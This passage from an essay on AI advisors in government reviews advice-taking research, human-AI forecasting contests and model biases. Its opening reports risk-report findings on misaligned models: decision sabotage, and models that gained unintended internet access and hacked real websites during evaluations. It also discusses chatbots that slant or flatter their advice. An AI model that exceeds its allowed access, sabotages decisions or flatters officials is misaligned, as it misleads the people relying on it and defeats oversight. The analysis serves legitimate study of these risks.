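Later reports changed the overall rating but gave no new reason to think governments were at greater risk. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) had already listed decision sabotage. The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April about the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, left it out because only a small group of outside customers could use that model. Anthropic restored it in August, when it judged catastrophic harm from outside use "unlikely compared with internal usage". *Making sense of the misalignment risk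 model*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, attributes the difference to less use, and more cautious use, outside the company.

In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the overall risk from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". It later explained that incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Mowshowitz writes that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents, which Anthropic discovered only after events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. Since Anthropic initially missed this in its own tests, a ministry might well miss a slanted memo from an AI advisor.

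The ratings also leave out much of the danger. The February report counted innocent mistakes, but Anthropic excluded "honest mistakes" in April, and Mowshowitz notes that the August report excludes them too. The later ratings therefore do not cover cases where a model repeats an error from its training and leads a government to pass a bad AI law.

Outside scrutiny of the August assessment was limited. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it redacted nothing and METR did not change its conclusions.

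### Many officials, one chatbot

When officials across a government use the same chatbot, its errors can also look like agreement among them. Marsh warns that an apparent consensus among officials may only reflect similar prompts to chatbots that give similar answers. Suppose five officials review a draft AI law, and each has a 20 per cent chance of missing a serious flaw. If their errors are independent, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases. If all five accept the same chatbot's answer, and it has the same 20 per cent error rate, they will all miss the flaw in one case out of five, and the minister will see five approvals of a flawed draft.

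Some government guidance could make this more likely by providing sample prompts for staff to copy. As answers pass up to senior officials and then to ministers, there is a risk that nobody asks why the advice put one principle ahead of another. A reviewer cannot detect the pattern from a single memo. Detecting it requires comparing how different teams use chatbots, which is difficult when much of that use is undocumented.

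Marsh supports trying several prompts for each question. This would help when an answer depends on the wording, but the model's training is the same for every prompt. Asking models from different developers would help more, unless they share the same errors.

### The comparison with human advisors

The best reply to this case is that human advisors have the same faults. Companies pay lobbyists to argue for their interests, and aides who want promotion have reason to flatter ministers. The sixteen people in Anthropic's survey were judging their own employer's model, and superforecasters as a group underestimated AI progress. Marsh acknowledges that bias and hidden influence existed in government long before chatbots. Officials should therefore compare a chatbot's advice with the advice they would otherwise receive, which is rarely impartial.

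Chatbots have one clear advantage over human advisors, which is that they are easier to test. A human advisor given Marsh's two emails would remember the first and probably guess the purpose of the second. A government could run hundreds of such tests on a chatbot before buying it and keep a record of every answer it later gave.

Human advisors also have advantages over AI advisors. A minister knows whom an industry lobbyist works for and can discount the advice accordingly, but may not know whether a chatbot is biased or in which direction. A flattering model can also mislead every department that uses it, rather than just one minister, as a flattering aide would.

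The effect of a chatbot's advice also depends heavily on whose advice it replaces. A small ministry without AI specialists might benefit even from a slightly biased model if its officials would otherwise rely on a company's lobbyist. But an AI company that consulted its own model instead of an independent expert would probably get worse advice about whether that model was safe to release.

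## The case that the result depends on how people use advice

A chatbot that spotted the flaws in Anthropic's staff survey would have improved the risk report only if someone had acted on its comments. A slanted memo about an AI bill does no harm if the official who reads it notices the slant and discards it. Researchers who study advice-taking, or human factors (how people work with machines), therefore examine when people follow advice as closely as they examine the advisor. The evidence includes physicians who follow wrong advice and staff who dismiss correct warnings after too many useless ones, but much of it comes from simpler experiments in which volunteers estimate a number or answer a question, receive advice, and then give a final answer.

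### Weight on advice

Psychologists call this design the judge-advisor framework. They developed it to study advice from other people, and according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), studies that put an AI system in the advisor's place surged around 2020. Their standard measure for numerical estimates is weight on advice, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between them:

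weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an official puts the chance that a new model will cross a danger threshold within a year at 10 per cent. A chatbot puts it at 40 per cent, and the official settles on 19 per cent. The official has moved 9 of the 30 points towards the chatbot's estimate, so the weight on advice is 0.3. The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely.

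The best weight depends on how accurate the advisor is compared with the person. If both are equally accurate and their errors are independent, a weight of 0.5 gives the smallest error on average, because the errors partly cancel out. If the advisor's typical error is half the size of the person's, the best weight rises to 0.8. Giving advice more weight can also make a judgement worse. If the true chance in the example were 12 per cent, the official would have done better to ignore the chatbot, and the low weight would have limited the error.

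### Discounting, aversion and appreciation

The official in the example is fairly typical. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion, and later experiments have repeatedly confirmed this. The average weight on advice is usually between 0.30 and 0.35, although people would generally be more accurate if they weighted the advice and their own estimate equally. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate better than they know the advisor's.

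Discounting advice may be more sensible than it looks in a laboratory. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a chapter of a thesis on advice-taking, argues that participants bring habits from ordinary life, where trusting too easily can do them serious harm. An official who has dealt with lobbyists has good reason to form the habit of discounting advice. This habit protects against a biased chatbot but also reduces the benefit of an accurate one.

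Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that advisors lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. This seems to be more true of machines than of people. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies, with more than 2,300 participants in total, in which people forecast either how well business students would do or how US states ranked by airline passengers. Participants could stake their bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's, usually their own. The model was more accurate in every study. People's errors were 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's for the students and nearly twice as large for the airlines. Yet participants who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to bet on it than those who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human. Watching the human make larger mistakes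 did not significantly reduce their willingness to bet on the human.

However, people often prefer a machine's advice to other people's before they have seen the machine fail. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice of 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. The average weight on advice was 0.45 when the researchers said it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they said it came from other people. Participants also preferred the algorithm when forecasting song rankings and romantic attraction. Academic researchers who tried to predict the result of the attraction experiment expected participants to prefer advice from people.

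The two findings are compatible, because Logg and colleagues gave their participants no record of the algorithm's performance. Trust in a machine can start high and fall quickly once people see its mistakes. AI advisors may therefore struggle to earn trust through a public track record, since an honest record includes mistakes. An official might give up on a chatbot after one well-publicised bad forecast and return to a human advisor whose record is worse but was never written down. There is a partial remedy. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a later paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Someone who consults an AI advisor but keeps the final decision can always do this.

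Logg and colleagues also tested 70 US national security professionals, most of them government employees or contractors, who resemble the people in AI governance more than most volunteers do. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source. When the researchers attributed the advice to an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than those of 301 members of the public who received the same advice. But the comparison rests on only three events, so it is weak evidence about how such professionals use advice.

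In research on language models, how much people liked an advisor was also a poor guide to how far they followed it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity, some after talking to a chatbot, some after talking to another person and some without advice. Participants rated the chatbot as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors. The average donation was £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, but none of the differences was statistically significant. There is no correct amount to give to charity, so the result does not show how people would respond to a chatbot that corrected a factual mistake.

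Confidence seems to matter more. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), a study of planning tasks, found that people kept less of the AI's text in their final plans when they were confident in their own ability, and more when they were confident in the AI. This pattern would improve decisions only if their confidence was justified. An overconfident executive, for example, would give advice too little weight when it was most useful.

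### The arithmetic of a yes-or-no decision

Weight on advice measures how far people move toward the advice, but a decision such as whether to release a model is often a choice between two options. The relevant measure is then how often people follow advice that contradicts their own view, counted separately for right and wrong advice.

Suppose a person is right 70 per cent of the time, an advisor 80 per cent, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 decisions, both are right in 56 (0.7 × 0.8), only the advisor is right in 24 (0.3 × 0.8), only the person is right in 14 (0.7 × 0.2), and both are wrong in 6. How the person uses the advice can affect only the 38 decisions on which the two disagree.

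If the person follows the advice in 60 per cent of the 24 cases where only the advice is right, they make 14.4 correct decisions. If they follow it in 30 per cent of the 14 cases where only they are right, they keep the right answer in the other 70 per cent, or 9.8 cases. Adding the 56 cases where both are right gives 80.2 correct decisions out of 100. If the person instead follows half of all contrary advice, right or wrong, the total is 56 + 12 + 7 = 75.

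However, people and chatbots often make the same mistakes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that human and machine judgements may be correlated because both rest on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions. For example, an official and a chatbot might both have absorbed the same cautious forecasts of AI progress. Suppose the person and the advisor are as accurate as before, but are both wrong in the same 18 of every 100 cases instead of 6. Then only the advisor is right in 12 cases (30 − 18), only the person is right in 2 (20 − 18), and both are right in 68. With the 60 and 30 per cent rates, the person's final decision is right in 68 + 7.2 + 1.4 = 76.6 cases.

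| Out of 100 decisions | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 68 |
| Only the advisor right | 24 | 12 |
| Only the person right | 14 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 18 |
| Correct if the person follows 60% of right and 30% of wrong advice | 80.2 | 76.6 |
| Correct if the person follows 50% of each | 75 | 75 |
| Correct if the person always follows the advisor | 80 | 80 |
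| Correct if the person always picks the right side in a disagreement | 94 | 82 |

If errors are independent, using the same advice better raises accuracy from 75 to 80.2 per cent. A person who follows half of all contrary advice would need an advisor that is right about 90 per cent of the time to do as well. Selective use can help even when the advisor is less accurate than the person. If the advisor were right only 60 per cent of the time, again with independent errors, the 60 and 30 per cent rates would still raise the person's accuracy from 70 to 72.4 per cent. Following half of the contrary advice would lower it from 70 to 65 per cent.

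When a person and an advisor make many of the same mistakes, the person loses most of the benefit of being selective about advice. Even someone who picked the right side in every disagreement would be correct only 82 per cent of the time, because both would agree on the wrong answer in the other 18 per cent of cases. A ministry could therefore gain more from a second source that makes different mistakes than from training its staff to question the chatbot.

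Selective use is also hard to achieve. The person in the first example, at 80.2 per cent, does barely better than someone who always follows the advisor, and does worse when errors overlap.

### Can people tell good advice from bad?

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. In recent experiments, participants have mostly done this badly.

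In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Some participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting one on others. In the first of three experiments, with 359 participants, those who consulted the chatbot followed it 92.7 per cent of the time when it was right and 79.8 per cent of the time when it was wrong. These rates include cases where people would have given the same answer anyway, so they cannot be used directly in the arithmetic above, but they show how little people distinguished between right and wrong advice.

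People solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles when working alone. With access to the chatbot, they solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to be right and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong. Access also raised their confidence by about 12 percentage points, although around half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In a later experiment, payment for correct answers and feedback after each puzzle did not eliminate the pattern.

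By these figures, people would still do better with the chatbot than without it if it were right half the time, averaging about 51 per cent accuracy rather than 45.8. On these puzzles, people who rarely questioned the chatbot would gain from any version that was right more than about 36 per cent of the time, if they used it in the same way. The benefit is exaggerated here because the puzzles have tempting wrong answers, which make people do badly without help.

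The rise in confidence could matter more in AI governance, where often nobody knows the answer. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), AI advice makes people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and they have a financial incentive to be accurate. A safety reviewer who consults an AI might therefore sign off instead of asking for another test.

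Showing people more of the AI's reasoning does not reliably help them spot errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that was right 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw only its overall verdict, while others also saw two separate assessments, one based on photographs and one on the car's specifications. Those who saw the extra assessments followed right advice more often (74.7 per cent of the time, compared with 69.8 per cent) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8 per cent, compared with 41.9 per cent). Their overall accuracy was about two percentage points higher, at 65 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants would have reached 75 per cent by always accepting the verdict.

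The change came from cases where the two assessments agreed. Participants treated agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had made the system equally accurate whether or not the assessments agreed. Both assessments came from the same underlying model, so their agreement was no more independent than agreement among officials who all consult one chatbot.

Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reached a more hopeful result in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*. They analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone were right 55.5 per cent of the time. Working with GPT-4o, which scored 71 per cent by itself, raised their accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points. A small Llama model, which scored only 39 per cent by itself, still raised it by an estimated 16 points. People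 improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they cannot have just been copying its answers.

The researchers then applied the same analysis to an older dataset in which 1,621 people received written AI advice with explanations but could not reply. People with advice did better than unaided people when the AI was right and worse on every question it got wrong. The comparison suggests that asking questions helps people get something useful from a flawed advisor, but it does not prove this, because the two datasets also used different AI systems and tasks. Shaw and Nave's participants could also converse with their chatbot, and it still misled them, perhaps because its instructions required it to stick to the wrong answer.

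Riedl and Weidmann also found that skill at working with AI is partly separate from skill at solving problems alone. The AI helped people more if they were better at inferring what information it had, but these people were no better at solving problems alone. So a ministry cannot assume its best analysts will also be the best at using a chatbot.

### Results across many experiments

The results of single experiments depend heavily on the task, so researchers have pooled them in meta-analyses. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread in scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone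 (g = −0.23).

The second result depended on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the meta-analysis shows both patterns with the same interface and equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
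| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, an AI advisor would work best with officials who already know the subject well, and the officials who most need help would be the worst at spotting its errors. Those officials would still usually do better with the advisor than without it.

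The 2024 study is now mainly of historical interest, because most of its experiments used simple classifiers and predate modern language models. The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. As in the 2024 study, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35).

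The negative figure is based on only 171 results, because few experiments measured how the AI performed alone. Results also varied widely between studies, and people checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the pattern has persisted, which suggests that people don't learn when to follow AI advice just because the AI is more capable.

Combinations of people and AI tended to do better when the two handled different parts of a task. Explanations from the AI were also associated with larger gains over people working alone, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect. The used-car experiment suggests caution about explanations, because they led people to follow more correct advice but didn't help them catch more errors.

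Poor experimental design may explain some of the disappointing results. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that people learn which sources to trust when they find out the right answer after each case, and raises the possibility that a lack of such learning explains part of the 2024 finding. Officials deciding on AI policy rarely get this feedback, so the experiments with worse results may be the more realistic ones.

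### When the advisor is much better than the person

One objection is that how people use advice will matter less as AI improves. If an advisor is nearly always right, people can follow its recommendations without being able to spot its errors. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that on decisions with checkable answers where AI already outperforms people, human involvement has repeatedly made results worse than the AI alone, unless someone designed the collaboration carefully. Shaw and Nave likewise accept that deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best choice.

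The arithmetic supports part of this objection. Suppose the advisor is right 95 per cent of the time, the person is still right 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. Someone who rejected the advice only when it was wrong would be right 98.5 per cent of the time, just 3.5 percentage points more often than someone who always followed it. But someone who, when they disagreed with the advisor, still followed 60 per cent of its right advice and 30 per cent of its wrong advice would be right only 86 per cent of the time overall, nine points below the advisor. So as advisors improve, people gain less from detecting bad advice and lose more by rejecting good advice, which they often do.

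Officials would also need to know that the advisor was better at the kind of question they were asking. A good record on other questions may not show this, as the superforecasters' poor predictions of AI progress demonstrated. Accuracy rates also count every mistake equally, but a company that wrongly delays a harmless model loses revenue, while one that wrongly releases a dangerous model may cause a catastrophe. If an advisor's few errors were mostly about dangerous models, a company that always followed its advice could build an excellent record before releasing a model that caused a catastrophe.

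## Whether models forecast better than the people they advise

Deferring to an AI advisor makes sense only if its judgement is better than the official's own. This is easiest to check in forecasting, because researchers can compare people's and models' answers to the same question with the actual outcome. Many AI governance decisions also involve a forecast, such as when models will be able to run a cyberattack unaided, or how many companies will obey a new rule.

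### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. For example, about a fifth of the events rated at 20 per cent should happen. Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. Suppose that 10 out of 100 new models will cross a danger threshold. A forecaster who gives every model a 10 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated but cannot say which models need attention. A forecaster who gives a 50 per cent chance to 20 models, including all 10 that will cross the threshold, and no chance to the other 80 is just as well calibrated and much more helpful.

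The Brier score rewards both qualities. It counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A forecast of 20 per cent scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. In the example of the 100 models, the first forecaster scores 0.09 and the second 0.05.

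### How the best models compare with the best people

ForecastBench is a continuing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that superforecasters led the models of October 2025 by 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of AI progress. The institute projected that the two would draw level around November 2026. In July 2026, four months before that date, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from xAI, Google DeepMind and a forecasting company called Cassi AI were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

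Some ForecastBench questions come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and AI systems had matched superforecasters on these by May. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and often concern one-off events. Cassi's system now ranks above the superforecasters on these, though the margin could easily be due to chance.

The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so to compare them with models' predictions it has to adjust for differences in difficulty between sets of questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that these superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in their reputation, but the institute itself acknowledges that the comparison grows less reliable with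 time.

Good Judgment's other objection is that a model can score well on market questions by copying the market. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August and, after allowing for the number of tests, found none that demonstrably beat the market price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. If an official can look up a market price, copying it does no harm. But there is seldom a market on whether a particular safeguard will hold, so parity on these questions may overstate what a model can do without a market price.

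The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids relying on an old human baseline by having ten professional forecasters, or "Pros", answer some of the same new questions as the AI systems, or "bots", each season. It hides the Pros' answers from the bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the Pros beat a team of the best bots by 20.03 points per question on Metaculus's scoring scale. By spring 2026, their lead had shrunk to 1.25 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points, which is far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot.

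AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. In August they held five of the top ten places, including first, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches and does not think they prove that AI systems are as good as the best human forecasters.

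Few officials are superforecasters, so these contests probably understate how much the models could help them. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research and other studies, reports that the median member of the public once ranked second on ForecastBench, behind the superforecasters, but had fallen to 22nd by October 2025 as language models moved ahead. On short-term questions with clear answers, the best AI systems very likely forecast better than most people who would consult them.

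However, an official using an ordinary chatbot does not have one of those specialised systems. Cassi's system splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. In spring, Metaculus also entered simpler bots, which gave a single commercial model a standard prompt and a news summary. None reached the top ten among the bots, and only one, based on GPT-5.1, reached the top 20. But Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that ordinary chatbots are only about six months behind the specialised systems.

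Asking more chatbots does not reliably close the gap. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots trailed the Pros by 12.08 points, far more than the team of ten did, because the weaker bots lowered its score. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, discussion improves accuracy among different models but not among copies of the same one.

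### Questions that models still find harder

In the spring tournament, the bots were 3.47 points ahead of the Pros on numeric questions, 2.51 points behind on yes-or-no questions and 5.02 points behind on multiple choice. Metaculus warns against drawing strong conclusions from these differences, since only nine questions were multiple choice.

Many forecasters think that AI does best when there are plenty of data, as with weather, sport and finance, and worse on geopolitical questions, where data are sparse. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes this view from a survey published in February 2026, before the latest results. The *Financial Times* ran a related test on American interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the AI system did only as well as the market and, according to its explanations, relied heavily on market prices. In September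 2025, superforecasters were certain of a rate cut, while the market put the probability in the low 90s and the AI at one point dropped below 90 per cent. Even on interest rates, where data are plentiful, a model may repeat a prevailing opinion when an official needs someone to question it.

Conditional questions matter most for policy. An official drafting a law wants to know how likely an accident is if the law passes and if it fails. Alexander writes that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought models were still behind the best superforecasters.

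Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Countries that pass strict AI laws might later have more accidents than others because earlier accidents prompted the laws. A model could correctly predict this pattern, and an official could wrongly conclude that strict laws cause accidents. To isolate the effect of a law, the model would have to compare cases that are alike in everything else that matters. Alexander says that at least one company attempts something like this but that nobody has studied how well it works.

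The evidence is more encouraging in economics, where experiments directly measure the effects of policies and other interventions. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) had models predict such effects from descriptions of the research. On 862 forecasts from 21 papers released since May 2026, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, a small fraction of the usual variation between people. The paper points out that decision-makers often have no experiment to consult, so a model only has to improve on human guesses. But the description of an experiment states exactly what the researchers changed and measured, whereas a bill on AI may change several things at once, and its drafters may not have decided how to measure success.

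### A trial with a deliberately poor assistant

A model can win forecasting tournaments without improving the forecasts of the people who consult it. *AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people forecast better with an AI assistant. The researchers randomly assigned one of three chatbots to each of 991 participants recruited online, who forecast in November 2023 what six quantities would be at the end of December.

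Two of the chatbots ran on GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, without internet access. The researchers told one to forecast as superforecasters do, by starting from how often similar things have happened (the base rate), adjusting for the specific case and stating its uncertainty. They told the other to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group received a much weaker model that was told not to forecast.

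Both GPT-4 Turbo assistants improved accuracy by 24 to 28 per cent compared with the control group. The poor assistant did slightly better than the good one, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 2024 preprint of *AI-Augmented Predictions* gives the results for each question. In the table, a participant's error is the distance between forecast and outcome, divided by the spread of the control group's errors, so lower numbers are better.

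| Question | Good assistant's own forecast | Poor assistant's own forecast | Average error, control group | Average error with good assistant | Average error with poor assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index of American transport shares | 6% too low | 13% too high | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 20% too high | 471% too high | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Computing rate of the bitcoin network | 49% too low | 57% too high | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
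| Commercial flights on 31 December | 4% too low | 46% too high | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers posted online in December | 55% too low | 322% too high | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Roubles to the dollar | 15% too low | 70% too high | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

The bitcoin question distorts the overall result. The correct answer was a very large number, and some participants seem to have given the price of a bitcoin instead. The median forecast in the poor assistant's group was about 100,000 times higher than in the other groups, which put it closer to the truth. Without this question, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41 per cent and the poor one by 29 per cent. The poor assistant also beat the control when the question was included. The researchers had not planned to exclude the question, so they treat the analysis without it as exploratory.

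To optimists, this suggests that an advisor can help without being accurate. The poor assistant's own forecasts were too high on every question, but its users had smaller average errors than the control group on five of the six, with only a slight difference on migration. A likely reason is that few people know even roughly how many commercial flights there are in a day. Someone whose guess is wrong by a factor of ten would do much better with a figure that is 46 per cent too high. Officials who know their subject make fewer such guesses and might gain less. Schoenegger and colleagues found no sign that weaker forecasters benefited more, but they measured skill with only a few quick questions.

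Pessimists can point to the results for the groups as a whole. Without the bitcoin question, the median error score was 0.15 in the control group, 0.11 with the good assistant and 0.28 with the poor one. The poor assistant seems to have prevented wild guesses, which lowered the average error, but made the typical forecast worse. A ministry that pools the views of a dozen officials has already removed much of the scatter in their forecasts, so it could gain little from such an assistant and still pick up its bias. This result is fragile too, because the poor assistant's group did best of the three when the bitcoin question is included. Schoenegger and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about groups.

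The trial also had no group that worked without a chatbot. The gains were measured against a weak chatbot that refused to forecast, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out that people would have done better alone, though they think this unlikely. The trial does not establish why the assistants helped. The numbers they supplied, the conversation, or the extra thought it prompted could have been the reason.

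The trial used GPT-4 Turbo, which is now three years old, so it is weak evidence about the quality of current advice. The 2026 survey of AI forecasting also mentions a newer human-AI pilot that linked people's collaborative traits to how well they did with an AI, but it calls the pilot preliminary. Repeating the trial with a 2026 model could show a larger gain, because the model would supply better forecasts, or it could show that people now make the model's forecasts worse. Schoenegger and colleagues raise the second possibility, citing chess, where a human partner meaningfully improved a computer's play for only about ten years.

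### When people adjust a forecast

Businesses had to decide how far to let people change a machine's forecast long before chatbots existed. For *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. Software predicted demand for each product, and staff could then change the figure. In three of the companies, their changes improved accuracy on average.

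Large adjustments to the software's sales forecasts tended to help most, while small ones often made the forecasts worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that staff were too optimistic about sales. People probably make large changes when they have information that the software lacks, such as a planned promotion, whereas small changes may be tinkering. By the same reasoning, an official who knows that a minister is about to withdraw a bill should override a chatbot's forecast that it will pass, but an official probably should not lower a forecast from 40 to 35 per cent because it feels a little high.

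Dietvorst and colleagues found that people are more willing to use a forecast if they can adjust it. Letting officials make some adjustments may therefore be worth a small loss of accuracy if they would otherwise ignore the forecast.

Averaging human and model forecasts may work better than letting either side revise its forecast after seeing the other's. *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (2024) showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median forecast of a human crowd and let them update their own. The models' accuracy improved by 17 to 28 per cent, but a simple average of the human and machine forecasts was more accurate than the updated forecasts. Both models are long obsolete, and an equally weighted average would now reduce the accuracy of a model that is much better than the person.

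### Forecasts of AI progress

Alexander writes that AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress, as did the superforecasters whom Todd scored. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a few famous maths problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, by the end of the year. AI solved one within months, so the forecast has a Brier score of about 0.90. A single surprise proves little, since one in 20 events with a 5 per cent chance should happen, and some experts doubt that forecasting AI poses a special problem. But Alexander says that the best forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

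Old training text is one possible cause, because a model whose text ends in spring has read nothing about the advances of summer and autumn. A small example comes from the trial by Schoenegger and colleagues, in which both assistants ran on GPT-4 Turbo, whose training text ended in April 2023. The good assistant predicted fewer than half as many AI papers as researchers posted that December. But the poor assistant predicted more than four times the true number, so the assistants' instructions mattered at least as much as the age of the text.

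Search only partly makes up for outdated training text. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a test in which models answered news questions less accurately as their training text aged. Over four years, accuracy fell by 21.5 per cent on true-or-false questions and 11.3 per cent on multiple choice. Giving the models current articles reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. The questions covered news in general, and the decline in accuracy does not show whether models expected too much change or too little.

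Search may help even less with forecasting AI progress. A model can use it to find last month's test scores, but not to determine whether the trend will continue, and the results also include published forecasts that were too low. The leading AI forecasters normally search for recent information before they answer, so search alone does not seem to have prevented the error about the Millennium Problems.

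Standard forecasting advice may add to the error. Metaculus prompts its own bots with the advice that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is sensible for treaties and elections but could make forecasts too low when a technology is improving quickly. An official who borrowed such a prompt would adopt the same assumption, perhaps without noticing.

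An older model also did poorly when it had the same information as people. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) gave people and GPT-4o identical evidence about 100 possible advances in AI research. People answered 73.0 per cent of the yes-or-no questions correctly, and GPT-4o answered 52.5 per cent correctly, little better than chance. Many of the events had already happened when people took part. The researchers told them to skip any they recognised, but half-remembered news could still have helped them. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may do much better.

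None of these studies isolates the effect of old training text on forecasts of AI progress. To do that, researchers would have to ask one model the same questions about AI with and without live search, and record how often it underestimated progress in each case. An official can run a rough version of this test by asking a chatbot for its forecast and then asking what would happen if the past year's trend continued. If the two answers differ widely, the forecast assumes a slowdown, and the official can ask what evidence supports that assumption.

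## Biases that models bring with them

A tendency to underestimate AI progress would matter less if language models were otherwise less biased than the people they advise. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, models exaggerated some human biases, showed others weakly or in reverse, and had a few that people mostly lack.

### How a bias gets into a model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. The model therefore tends to reproduce the most common patterns in that text, as Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) explain in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*. The text contains people's reasoning errors, which the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) lists as one of three root causes of models' cognitive biases.

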